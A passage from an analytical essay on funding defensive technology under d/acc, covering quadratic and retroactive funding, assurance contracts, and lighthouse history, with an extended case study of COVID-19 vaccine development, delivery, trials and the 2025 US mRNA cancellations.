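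Nielsen's example was the COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers kept almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times as much profit, because other companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. Such low returns are normal. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. An open-source vaccine would probably earn its inventor even less, so d/acc makes its own funding problem harder by asking people to publish their work. Buterin conceded this in 2025, writing that the aim of minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models".

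Markets do supply a lot of safety, and Nielsen (2024) has since tried to explain when, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, using refrigerators as an example. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). This removed a danger to buyers, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which no buyer would notice in the kitchen. It took decades of science and a treaty to get rid of them. Commerce helped even then, as the largest producer, DuPont, backed the treaty partly because it had been working on substitutes for more than ten years.

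Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, turned this into a general rule. Markets supply safety well when the customer bears the harm quickly and can see where it came from, as in a plane crash. They supply it poorly when the harm is slow or hard to trace, or when it falls on other people. By that rule, a company might do well selling secure phones but would find it hard to sell sewage monitors.

Of Nielsen's examples, fire best supports the critics. He estimates that it cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Most of that was spending on protection, and damage made up a much smaller part. Builders and owners do much of this spending because fire codes require them to install alarms, sprinklers and safer materials. A government that can write a workable code and send inspectors can evidently get a great deal of protection without paying for most of it.

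d/acc has several answers to Nielsen. One is to sell whatever can be sold. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator in London, launched a program for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's essay, with an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Buterin also says that several of the projects Balvi supports are building businesses on open-source work. The liability rules he accepted in 2025, which a later section covers, would make carelessness more expensive and so come closest to the change in the market that Nielsen asked for. They also need courts.

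Buterin defends the appeal to values as well. In the interview he said that the people building advanced technology are "very far from profit-maximizing", so a good argument can directly change what they want to build. He is probably right about some of them. But he also said that when he praises a goal on his blog, Ethereum developers tend to change about 10 percent of what they do and describe the other 90 percent differently.

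For projects that can't make money at all, his answer is to design better ways of giving it away.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018. People donate to the projects they like, and a matching pool tops up each donation by an amount that depends mostly on how many people gave. If the donors to a project give *c₁*, *c₂* and so on up to *cₙ*, the project receives

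*F* = (√*c₁* + √*c₂* + … + √*cₙ*)²

If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project receives 100², or $10,000. The donors supplied $100 of that, and the matching pool has to supply the other $9,900. If one person gives $100 alone, the project receives 10², or $100, with no match.

Besides favoring popular projects, the formula leads even selfish donors to fund the right amount of a public good. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, an extra dollar from donor *i* raises the project's funding at a rate of *S*/√*cᵢ* dollars. A selfish donor keeps giving until that extra funding is worth exactly a dollar to her. If she values each further dollar of project funding at *vᵢ*, she stops when *vᵢS*/√*cᵢ* = 1, or √*cᵢ* = *vᵢS*. Adding this up over all the donors gives *S* = *S*(*v₁* + … + *vₙ*), so the values must add up to 1. The last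 dollar spent is then worth exactly a dollar to everyone combined, which is the textbook condition for the right amount of a public good.

But somebody has to fill the pool. If each of the 1,000 households in the example gave one cent, the formula would award the full $10,000 for the sewage monitor. The households would contribute $10, and the other $9,990 would have to come from the pool. Quadratic funding is a clever way to find out what people want, but it raises hardly any money. Foundations, crypto companies and rich individuals fill the pool. It is usually too small to pay every match in full, so organizers shrink the matches, and the result about the last dollar no longer holds.

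Quadratic funding is mathematically compatible with public provision, since a government could fill the pool from taxes just as well as donors could. The government would pay for public goods while citizens chose the projects, which should address much of Buterin's worry about officials picking favorites.

Cheating is a bigger problem than selfishness. The formula assumes that donors decide independently, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that it is extremely fragile when they don't. Two conspirators who each contributed a billion dollars could direct almost the entire pool to their own project and get their money back.

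Buterin's repair treats the match as a sum over pairs of donors. In the example of 100 people giving $1 each, there are 4,950 pairs and each attracts $2, for a total of $9,900. His "pairwise-bounded" version caps what any one pair can attract, so an attacker who controls *k* accounts can take at most a fixed amount times *k*², no matter how much money the attacker puts in.

That limit is useful only if fake accounts are hard to get. Buterin gave the example of someone buying people's digital identities in a Ghanaian village for $35 each. For most people, the most dependable proof that they are one distinct person is still a passport or national identity card. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide which citizen is donating, but a government office still has to issue the document.

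### Juries and dependency graphs

Buterin also acknowledges that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest in which projects have to put a lot of effort into campaigning. Apps that people see every day get money, while the obscure software they run on gets none. A working sewage monitor would also struggle to get funding, since people would rarely hear about it.

One alternative is retroactive funding, which rewards projects after they have proved useful. Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, lets a smaller group of experts decide which projects to reward. Buterin thinks this makes popularity matter less but makes it more valuable to be friends with the experts.

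In deep funding, Buterin's latest attempt, jurors judge whether project A or project B contributed more to some outcome C, and by how much. They don't have to estimate what a project is worth to humanity, because people are bad at judging absolute values. In a well-known study that Buterin cites, respondents offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

The answers go into a dependency graph, a map of which projects rely on which others. Suppose a wallet app has $100,000 to pass on and depends on two code libraries. If jurors think one library contributed three times as much as the other, it gets $75,000 and the other gets $25,000. Each library can then pass some of its share to the projects it depends on, so money eventually reaches the obscure software.

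A large graph contains far more comparisons than people could make. Anyone may therefore submit an AI model that fills in the whole graph, while jurors judge a small random sample of the comparisons, with plenty of time for each. Buterin calls the AI models the engine and the humans the steering wheel. The final result is the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' judgments.

This design is sensible for software, because programs list the other programs they use. It is harder to see how it would work for an outbreak that never happened. Jurors would have to decide how much credit to give the laboratory, the people who sampled the sewage, or luck, with no file listing those dependencies. Like quadratic funding, the method divides money that somebody else has to provide.

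### Lighthouses, lifeboats and refunds

The economist Eli Dourado is more hopeful. In *The political economy of d/acc*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Dourado (2024) argued that the problem is old and that economic history is full of privately provided public goods. He suggested that people who want to reduce the risks of AI without central control should study how earlier generations solved problems with the same structure and whether those solutions still work.

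The lighthouse is the most famous case of this kind. Economists from John Stuart Mill to Paul Samuelson used it as an example of a service government must supply, because a ship can use the light without paying. In "The Lighthouse in Economics" (1974), Ronald Coase found that private operators had built many English lighthouses and still ran 22 of the 46 in England and Wales in 1820. Shipowners paid in port, based on the ship's size and the lights it had passed.

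David Van Zandt replied in 1993 that these businesses depended on the government. The Crown granted the right to run a light, fixed the toll and made shipowners pay it, often through customs officers. Under the four forms of public provision, this counts as private operation with a government mandate. In 2018, Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso found a more fully private example. A private lightship anchored in the Thames estuary in the 1730s made a profit without official help in collecting payments, until the public lighthouse authority gained control of it.

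Coase was right that the state didn't have to run lighthouses, but it usually had to make people pay for them, as Van Zandt argued. Payment could be enforced at the port because every ship had to stop there sooner or later. The water bill could serve the same purpose for a sewage monitor. A town could hire a private company to run the monitor and add a dollar to each month's bill. This would be cheap and efficient, but the payment wouldn't be voluntary.

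Britain's lifeboats are a better example for Dourado's side. The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a charity founded in 1824, runs more than 230 stations and rescues people whether or not they have donated. It spends more than £200 million a year, mostly from donations and bequests. Critics of d/acc tend to think only a state can sustain this kind of steady, round-the-clock work. But a government coastguard still takes the emergency calls and sends out the boats, and it is much easier to raise money for dramatic rescues than for tests that come back negative.

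In 1998 Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a "dominant assurance contract", a form of voluntary funding designed to work without donors' sympathy. An ordinary assurance contract, like a Kickstarter campaign, takes people's money only if enough of them sign up. That protects donors from wasting money on a project with too little support, but they may still not bother to sign. Tabarrok's version adds a reason to sign: if the campaign fails, the organizer pays a bonus to everyone who signed.

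Suppose an organizer offers to provide the monitor if all 1,000 households in the town sign up to pay $10 each, and promises signers a refund plus $1 if anyone refuses. If all the others sign, a household gains $40 by signing too. If any other household refuses, a signer still gains $1. Signing is better in both cases, so selfish households should all sign and the organizer should never have to pay the bonus.

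Because every household must sign, one that dislikes the organizer or is on vacation can make the plan fail. The organizer could settle for 800 signatures at $12.50 each, but then a household that expects 800 others to sign does better by staying out. Probably 800 households would pay and 200 would benefit without paying, which is a bit unfair but still gets the monitor built. The organizer also has to judge correctly what people want, because a failed campaign could cost up to $799 in bonuses.

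Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas reported in 2021 that refund bonuses could raise the success rate of campaigns in laboratory experiments by half or more. Few people have tried the bonuses outside the laboratory, however, and 1,000 households are much easier to sign up than 100 million.

### How much money there is

Most of these schemes distribute money, so the amount available matters. d/acc's largest windfall came in 2021, when the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge quantity of it without his asking. He gave a large part to CryptoRelief, an Indian COVID-19 fund led by the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal. He expected the fund to get at most $25 million for the coins before the price collapsed, but it got about $470 million.

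According to Buterin's interview, the group spent more than half of that on the COVID-19 response and on India's longer-term medical infrastructure. One grant paid for about 160 million syringes for the government's vaccination campaign, an example of a donor helping a state do its job. The roughly $100 million that CryptoRelief returned to Buterin in January 2022 became the basis of Balvi. Buterin gave another part of the windfall, then valued at about $665 million, to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for governments to regulate AI.

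Quadratic funding is much smaller. Gitcoin, its best-known program, had reported a little over $60 million in grants in total by 2025, most of it for software. In fiscal year 2024 alone, Congress gave about $2.8 billion to three federal programs that develop drugs and vaccines against biological threats, buy them when there is no commercial market, and stockpile them.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
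|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief's sale of Buterin's gift | About $470 million | Once, in 2021 |
| CryptoRelief's transfer that started Balvi | About $100 million | Once, in 2022 |
| Gitcoin grants | Just over $60 million | 2019 to 2025 |
| Optimism's third round of retroactive funding | About $100 million in its own tokens | Once, in January 2024 |
| Three US biodefense programs | About $2.8 billion | Every year, at roughly the 2024 level |

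At that rate, the three programs spend Gitcoin's total in about eight days and the whole CryptoRelief windfall in two months. They are only part of what one country spends. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed about $10 billion more in international funding each year for pandemic preparedness. A windfall the size of CryptoRelief's would cover a little over two weeks of that additional funding.

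Philanthropy outside crypto can also reach the scale of a government program. The Gates Foundation alone spends more than $8 billion a year, although most of that goes to existing diseases and poverty. Governments don't reliably fund what voluntary donors leave out. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress provided only a small fraction of it, even though COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans. The critics' second premise, that voluntary funding supplies too little protection, seems right for anything that needs money every year in every town. It is much weaker for research, because $100 million can pay for many laboratories.

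Large donations pose a separate problem for d/acc because they come from a few very rich people, who decide what to support. At Balvi, Buterin and a small circle of advisers decide. They can act quickly and back odd ideas that a committee would reject, and nobody has to pay taxes for it. But if a town relied on them to fund its sewage monitor and they lost interest, residents could not vote to keep the funding.

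## What the COVID-19 vaccine programs show

Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, is the critics' best example of a capable state supplying protection. The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services announced it on May 15, 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Production took months longer than they had hoped, but Americans outside the trials started getting shots on December 14, 2020, and no earlier vaccine had been developed so quickly.

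In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin cited the "really powerful vaccines" that people developed within a year as an example of how much good technology does. Whether the vaccines also support the case for strong government depends on what the government did at each step and what would have happened without its involvement.

### Research before the pandemic

Most vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine, which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced the federal money behind four inventions these vaccines need. The first is tiny particles of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells. The second is a set of chemical changes that keep the mRNA from causing severe inflammation.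 For the third, researchers worked out the shape of the virus's spike protein before the virus enters a cell, and for the fourth, they found a way to turn all this into a vaccine for humans.

Lalani and colleagues matched federal grants to the inventors on 121 patents and to other researchers in the field. They found that US agencies spent at least $337 million on directly related work from 1985 through 2019. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid $116 million of this, mostly for basic science, and the Department of Defense paid $72 million. The other $148 million came from BARDA, the federal agency that develops medical defenses against pandemics and attacks, which awarded it to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine. The total is probably a large underestimate, since it leaves out $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants, as well as Canadian and German money.

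Spread over 35 years, $337 million is less than $10 million a year. Donors can afford that, and CryptoRelief's windfall alone would have covered it. Finding a donor willing to keep paying for decades while the method had no product would have been harder. Public agencies did keep paying, but they didn't always choose well. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the chemical changes, repeatedly failed to win grants for her mRNA work in the 1990s, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. More funders with different tastes might have helped her, which supports d/acc's approach to research.

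### Six candidates

In the spring of 2020, nobody knew which kind of vaccine would work. *COVID-19* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how officials backed six candidates that used three technologies. If each candidate had a 40 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. The chances weren't fully independent, because a basic flaw in mRNA vaccines would have ruined two candidates at once. That shared risk was a good reason to spread the money over several technologies.

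Between March and November 2020, the government awarded the six companies about $12.8 billion for development, manufacturing and an initial 600 million doses. Each production award in the table was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Initial production award | When the government paid | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
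| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Never |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | Never |

About $3 billion of these awards was for vaccines that Americans never received outside trials. That would be a scandal in most government purchasing, but here the government could not know in advance which companies would fail.

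Moderna's contracts show how government money sped up its vaccine. In April 2020 the company got $430 million for clinical trials and other development. In August it got a production contract at $12.25 a dose, with another $3 a dose if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021. Moderna beat that deadline by six weeks, so the bonus on 100 million doses was worth $300 million. The government paid in installments without waiting for authorization, and officials told GAO that this helped the company's cash flow. The government could have ended the contract if the vaccine failed, but it would have lost much of what it had already spent.

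A company would normally be reluctant to make millions of doses before its trial ends, because it has to throw them away if the trial fails. With the government taking on much of that risk, companies began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. They also overlapped some stages of testing, though according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), every company still checked safety and antibodies in a small group before testing thousands of people.

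The government also did things that no charity could have done. By December 2020, it had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make suppliers put the vaccine makers' orders first for 18 supply contracts. These orders mattered because some items that normally shipped within a week were taking four to twelve weeks. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. But officials later reported that the priority orders were starting to crowd out makers of other lifesaving medicines and the seasonal flu vaccine.

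The government chose one supplier badly. It had been paying Emergent BioSolutions since 2012 to stay ready for a pandemic, and the company's Baltimore plant made ingredients for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. The plant was so short of qualified people that Defense Department staff filled in as quality inspectors. In early 2021 Emergent mixed up ingredients and spoiled up to 15 million doses' worth of Janssen's vaccine. Congressional investigators later put the total waste at nearly 400 million doses' worth.

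Supporters of d/acc could also object that the public paid for the vaccines but the formulas stayed private. The companies had developed them before Warp Speed, in some cases with government help, and the government got few rights to them. Five of the six contracts let the government bring in another manufacturer if a company walked away or went bankrupt, but not if it raised its price. Lalani and colleagues report that the United States paid Pfizer $19.50 a dose in 2020 and $30.48 in 2022, and that Pfizer planned to charge insurers $110 to $130 once the government stopped buying. A government that shared Buterin's views could have required companies to publish their formulas in return for its money. But Pfizer wouldn't accept even the clause about another manufacturer, so it might have refused to sign.

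### Pfizer's purchase contract

Pfizer is the strongest example for d/acc in the American program, because it took no US money for development. Under its July 2020 contract, the government would pay only for doses delivered after authorization, so taxpayers would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer also kept the program's federal inspectors out of its factories, and it still got authorization a week before Moderna.

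Pfizer did rely on public money in other ways. Its German partner, BioNTech, received $445 million from the German government to speed up development and expand manufacturing. Lalani and colleagues argue that the two companies couldn't have made the vaccine without licensed technologies from American public research. Pfizer also had a promise of nearly $2 billion in sales before its main trial began. It would probably have gone ahead without that promise, though perhaps with fewer production lines, because it had more than $40 billion in annual revenue and could see that every government would want a vaccine.

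Moderna, by contrast, had never brought a product to market, and it needed a 30,000-person trial and a network of factories within months. Public development money therefore matters most to small companies, which d/acc needs in order to spread production more widely. Without that money, the pandemic would probably have left the mRNA business more concentrated among large companies like Pfizer.

### From the warehouse to the arm

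The United States was much better at buying vaccines than at giving them to people. Between December and mid-February, companies released about eight million doses a week. The federal government divided them among 64 states, territories and cities, which passed them on to hospitals and pharmacies. State officials often didn't know how many doses would come or when. Without that information, a rural county couldn't plan when to book a hall and tell people to come.

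The federal planning exercises had left out some local health departments. On January 12, 2021, the health secretary recommended opening vaccination to everyone over 65 instead of 75. One group that GAO interviewed said local communities had done little or no planning for this. Before vaccinations began, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had made about $340 million available to states and cities to prepare. That was less than 3 percent of the first $12.8 billion in awards to vaccine companies.

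VaccinateCA, a volunteer group, started in California that January. Its volunteers phoned pharmacies and hospitals, asked whether they had vaccine and who could get it, and posted the answers on a website. They found doses that people had been unable to find through official channels. The project soon covered the whole country and supplied data to Google, with roughly a million dollars in donations. The federal government knew where it had shipped doses, but reports of who had used them could take four or five days to reach the CDC, and shipping records didn't show which pharmacies would vaccinate a 75-year-old that day.

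This is good evidence that volunteers can sometimes collect local information faster than a government can. It is weaker evidence that they can replace the government, which had paid for every dose on VaccinateCA's list. Any state health department could have hired people to make the same phone calls, but few did. That was a failure of state capacity in a country with plenty of money.

Delivery had improved a good deal by spring. Companies released an average of 24 million doses a week between late February and late March, and by March 27 providers had reported giving about 148 million of the 181 million doses the government had distributed.

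### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Britain bought vaccines in much the same way but delivered them faster at first. The government set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 and soon appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who specialized in drug companies, to lead it. By the end of the year the taskforce had secured 357 million doses of seven vaccines for a population of about 67 million. It also helped build a register of trial volunteers, which sped up recruitment. In December 2020 the National Audit Office, Britain's equivalent of GAO, reported that buying and making vaccines and delivering them in England could cost up to £11.7 billion.

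The National Health Service (NHS) then had a large advantage because nearly everyone in Britain is registered with a family doctor, so it knew who was over seventy and how to reach them. By mid-February 2021 it had given a first dose to 15 million people, about twice the share of the population that had received one in the United States. Part of the difference came from delaying second doses for up to twelve weeks, which freed more vaccine for first doses. But having a register and a network of clinics from long before the pandemic made it much easier to use the supply.

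Some of Britain's capacity was temporary. Bingham's team relied heavily on people from industry, and a state can evidently acquire capacity in a few months by hiring the right people and lose it when they leave. In a lecture at Oxford in 2021, Bingham complained that the civil service lacked scientific and commercial skills and was too attached to process. In 2022 the government sold an unfinished vaccine manufacturing center on which it had spent more than £200 million, and the private buyer later stopped the work.

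### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Estimates of how many lives vaccines saved differ by a factor of about eight. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then simulated the same year without vaccines and counted the extra deaths. Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths by December 8, 2021. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths. These are deaths above the number expected in normal times, so they include many people who died without a test.

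A later study by John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that the vaccines saved only 2.5 million lives, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million, even though it covered 2020 to 2024. Ioannidis explained the gap in *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025), an article on the European AIDS Treatment Group's website. He thinks the early studies overestimated how well the vaccines worked, didn't account enough for how quickly protection faded, and used less credible figures for how often the virus killed.

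Such disagreements have large effects because the quantities multiply. Ignoring any effect on transmission, the number of deaths prevented is roughly

infections among vaccinated people × risk of death without a vaccine × share of deaths the vaccine prevents

Suppose a billion vaccinated people catch the virus. If 0.6 percent would otherwise have died and the vaccine prevents 90 percent of those deaths, it saves 5.4 million people. If the figures are 0.2 percent and 60 percent, it saves 1.2 million. Either pair of assumptions could be plausible for some mix of ages and variants.

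Watson and colleagues also assumed that, without vaccines, people would have mixed as much as they did in 2021. But as hospitals filled, many people would have stayed at home and governments would have brought back restrictions. The model therefore probably overestimates the deaths vaccines prevented, although it leaves out the benefit of avoiding those restrictions. Herd protection explains much less of the gap, because Watson and colleagues attributed 79 percent of the deaths prevented to direct protection of the vaccinated.

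A third estimate, by researchers at the University of Southern California and Brown University, is that vaccination prevented 2.4 million deaths in 141 countries in its first eight months, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. That is close to Ioannidis's total for nearly four years. "Several million" seems a safer summary than either extreme.

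The vaccines were a bargain on any of these figures. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (2026) that developing and delivering them cost $79.4 billion and produced benefits worth at least $6.4 trillion. That estimate relies on the Watson model, but even if its lowest figure is crudely divided by eight to match Ioannidis, the benefits are still about ten times the cost.

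But the government programs don't deserve credit for all of the vaccines' value. If private companies would have produced the same vaccines six months later without help, the programs deserve credit only for the lives saved by having them six months earlier. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay would have been, and Pfizer's example suggests it would have been shorter for some vaccines than for others.

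### Approvals and human challenge trials

Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorized it eleven months later. Nearly all that time went into testing and manufacturing, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved very little time. Buterin blames regulators for delaying the vaccines and complains that bioethics tends to treat twenty deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from delay as a statistic.

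The last step, authorization, gives him some support. Pfizer applied on November 20, 2020, and the FDA took three weeks to grant it. Britain's regulator finished nine days sooner. Scarce doses limited how much faster Americans could have been vaccinated, but nine days mattered in nursing homes, where the virus was killing thousands of people a week.

AstraZeneca's vaccine is a better example. When a participant fell ill in September 2020, the British trial restarted within a week, while the American one stayed on hold for nearly seven weeks. The FDA never authorized the vaccine. Tens of millions of doses sat unused in the United States while other countries were using the same vaccine to save lives, until the government decided in the spring of 2021 to give the doses away.

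The case for caution is that some dangers show up only after millions of people have had a vaccine. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing Janssen's vaccine because of six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among the roughly seven million Americans who had received it. No trial of normal size would have detected a risk of one in a million. Finding it required someone to collect reports from across the country and notice the pattern, which is a job for a public agency.

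The strongest complaint is about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for people to catch the virus on their own. Pfizer enrolled about 43,500 people, but only 170 had fallen ill by the main analysis, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Since the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent.

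A challenge trial needs far fewer people. Tens of thousands of volunteers signed up for one in 2020 through 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit, but no regulator approved one in time to test the first vaccines. The first COVID-19 challenge study began in London in March 2021 and did not test a vaccine. Researchers put the virus into the noses of 36 healthy young adults. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. At that rate, a trial that gave 50 volunteers a vaccine and 50 a placebo would produce about 25 infections in the placebo group, enough to detect a very effective vaccine.

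A trial like this in young volunteers shows little about how a vaccine works in the elderly, and 100 people are too few to reveal rare side effects. It would still have helped researchers sort good candidates from bad ones months earlier. Small developers would benefit most, because they can't pay for a trial with 43,000 participants. The British government paid for the London study, which came late but before anyone else's.

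### COVAX and the limits of national programs

Warp Speed and the Vaccine Taskforce had no duty to protect foreigners. COVAX, a program led by the WHO and two international vaccine organizations, was supposed to fill that gap by buying doses for many countries together, with donors paying for the poorer countries' doses. Its goal for 2021 was to deliver about two billion doses, but it delivered fewer than half that many.

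By December 8, 2021, about 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues blame the low coverage in low-income countries on a shortage of supply, which worsened because some countries took a larger share of the world's vaccine, companies broke delivery commitments to COVAX, and doses sometimes arrived close to their expiry dates. India, where COVAX expected to get much of its early supply, restricted exports in the spring of 2021 during a severe wave of infections. Watson and colleagues estimate that reaching COVAX's target of 20 percent coverage everywhere would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries, and that reaching the WHO's target of 40 percent would have more than doubled the number prevented.

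COVAX had a central office but very little power. It couldn't tax rich countries, stop them from buying ahead of it or force India to export. In that sense it failed for the same reason as a voluntary collection for a town's sewage monitor. A critic of d/acc could conclude that the world needs a stronger international buyer. But building more state capacity in rich countries wouldn't have solved the problem, because the countries that got vaccines before COVAX did were mostly capable states doing what their voters wanted. Buterin's goal of vaccines that people can make locally has an advantage here, since a country with its own factory and an open recipe doesn't have to wait for a foreign government to share doses.

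### RaDVaC, Corbevax and PopVax

Three projects came closer to that goal than Warp Speed did. The table shows who paid for or carried out each step.

| Project | Design | Trials | Manufacture | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaDVaC | Volunteers, later with money from Balvi | No controlled trial of protection | Individuals and small laboratories | None, since the recipe is free |
| Corbevax | Private donors, building on NIH-funded work | Biological E, with public and international support | Biological E | Mainly the Indian government |
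| PopVax | Balvi and others | NIH agreed to run and pay for the first one | PopVax | No approved product to buy |

RaDVaC, short for Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, is the purest example of d/acc. In the spring of 2020, a group of scientists around Boston designed a vaccine that people could mix from mail-order ingredients and spray into their own noses. They published the recipe and tried the vaccine on themselves within weeks, but staying healthy was little evidence that it worked, because people who mix their own vaccine probably also avoid crowded places. RaDVaC showed that a few volunteers can quickly design and make a vaccine candidate. They had no cheap way to find out whether it protected anybody, though a challenge trial might have given them one.

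Corbevax got much further. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi led its development at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine. They used yeast to make a piece of the spike protein, an old and cheap method that many vaccine manufacturers already know, and they didn't patent the result. Private donors, including a vodka company, supplied most of the roughly $7 million for the work in Texas. Hotez's team could move quickly because it had already developed a vaccine against SARS, a related virus, with NIH money. It had finished that vaccine by 2016 but couldn't find anyone, public or private, to pay for human trials, because SARS had disappeared and funders had lost interest.

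Biological E, a company in Hyderabad, tested and made Corbevax. India's biotechnology department supported the trials, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a fund financed mostly by governments, also helped. In June 2021 India's health ministry agreed to pay about $200 million in advance for 300 million doses, much as Warp Speed had done with its six companies. In the main trial, Corbevax produced a stronger antibody response than the Indian version of AstraZeneca's vaccine. The trial didn't directly measure how many infections the vaccine prevented. India authorized Corbevax at the end of December 2021 and used it to vaccinate tens of millions of children, and the WHO approved it for emergency use in January 2024.

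Corbevax is probably the best model for combining d/acc with public provision. Donors paid for an open design, a private company manufactured the vaccine, and a government bought it in bulk. Indonesia produced its own version. But Corbevax reached the public a year after Pfizer's vaccine, partly because its developers had much less money at the start. An American contract in the summer of 2020 might have made it available months earlier.

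PopVax, another company in Hyderabad, is working on mRNA vaccines that it hopes will protect against a wider range of coronaviruses. Balvi, Buterin's fund, paid for some of the early work, but PopVax turned to a government when it needed to test a vaccine on people. In 2024 the NIH selected PopVax's COVID-19 candidate for a first human trial under Project NextGen, a federal program for better vaccines, and agreed to cover the cost. Such a trial measures safety and antibodies in a small group, so it can't establish whether the vaccine prevents disease. Someone will have to pay for a much larger trial before any health ministry has a reason to buy the vaccine.

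### The 2025 cancellations

In August 2025 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began shutting down 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. That is more than the government had directly invested in the technology before the pandemic, by Lalani and colleagues' count. Three months earlier the department had canceled $766 million in awards to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other kinds of influenza that might cause a pandemic.

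The main benefit of the mRNA vaccines was protection against severe illness, and the evidence for it is strong. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* (2025) cites an analysis of 50 studies in which the two mRNA vaccines were 84 to 86 percent effective at preventing hospitalization among adults. Effectiveness later fell to between 50 and 80 percent, depending on the season and the group. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and protection against infection does fade quickly. The academy's president, Victor Dzau, called Warp Speed a model for future emergencies. President Trump launched Warp Speed in his first term, and his administration later canceled the mRNA projects.

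In December 2025 CEPI promised Moderna up to $54 million for a large trial of its bird flu vaccine, about 7 percent of the support the company had lost. Private investment didn't replace the rest. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company had no plans to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, because opposition from US officials had made the market too uncertain. The following month the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu because it objected to the trial's design, but it reversed the decision about a week later.

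The cancellations support both sides. Losing $500 million mattered and Moderna needed CEPI, which shows that private funders can't easily replace a government. As critics of d/acc argue, companies depend on public buyers for pandemic vaccines because nobody else will pay for a product that may never be used. But the same dependence let one department halt much of a field within months, on weak scientific grounds, which is the sort of damage Buterin expects from a powerful central authority.

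Congress could make such decisions harder by writing longer commitments into law, though a determined administration can find ways around them. A more reliable protection is to have several public buyers that don't all depend on the outcome of one election. CEPI could help Moderna because CEPI is funded by many countries, including Norway, Germany and Japan. To do the same for all 22 projects, it would need a much larger budget, most of which those governments would have to provide.

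## Disease surveillance, public-health agencies and clean indoor air

Even a fast vaccine arrives months after the virus. Until then, protection depends on spotting the outbreak, testing people, cleaning the air and getting infected people to stay home. Buterin's story about a pandemic in 2042 describes all of these in enough detail to check whether they would work.

### The arithmetic of 2042

In the story, filters and ventilation are so common that most people take no special precautions against the new virus. Buterin then supposes that 60 percent of people put on a mask when their air tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. This pushes the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below 1, and Buterin doesn't credit the vaccine with ending the outbreak.

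Suppose the 60 percent avoid all transmission. A case that would have infected *R* people now infects 0.4*R*, so the outbreak shrinks if *R* without masks is below 2.5. The original COVID-19 virus had an *R* of roughly 2.5 to 3. The story is quite believable for a virus like that, because filters would have had to remove at most a sixth of its transmission.

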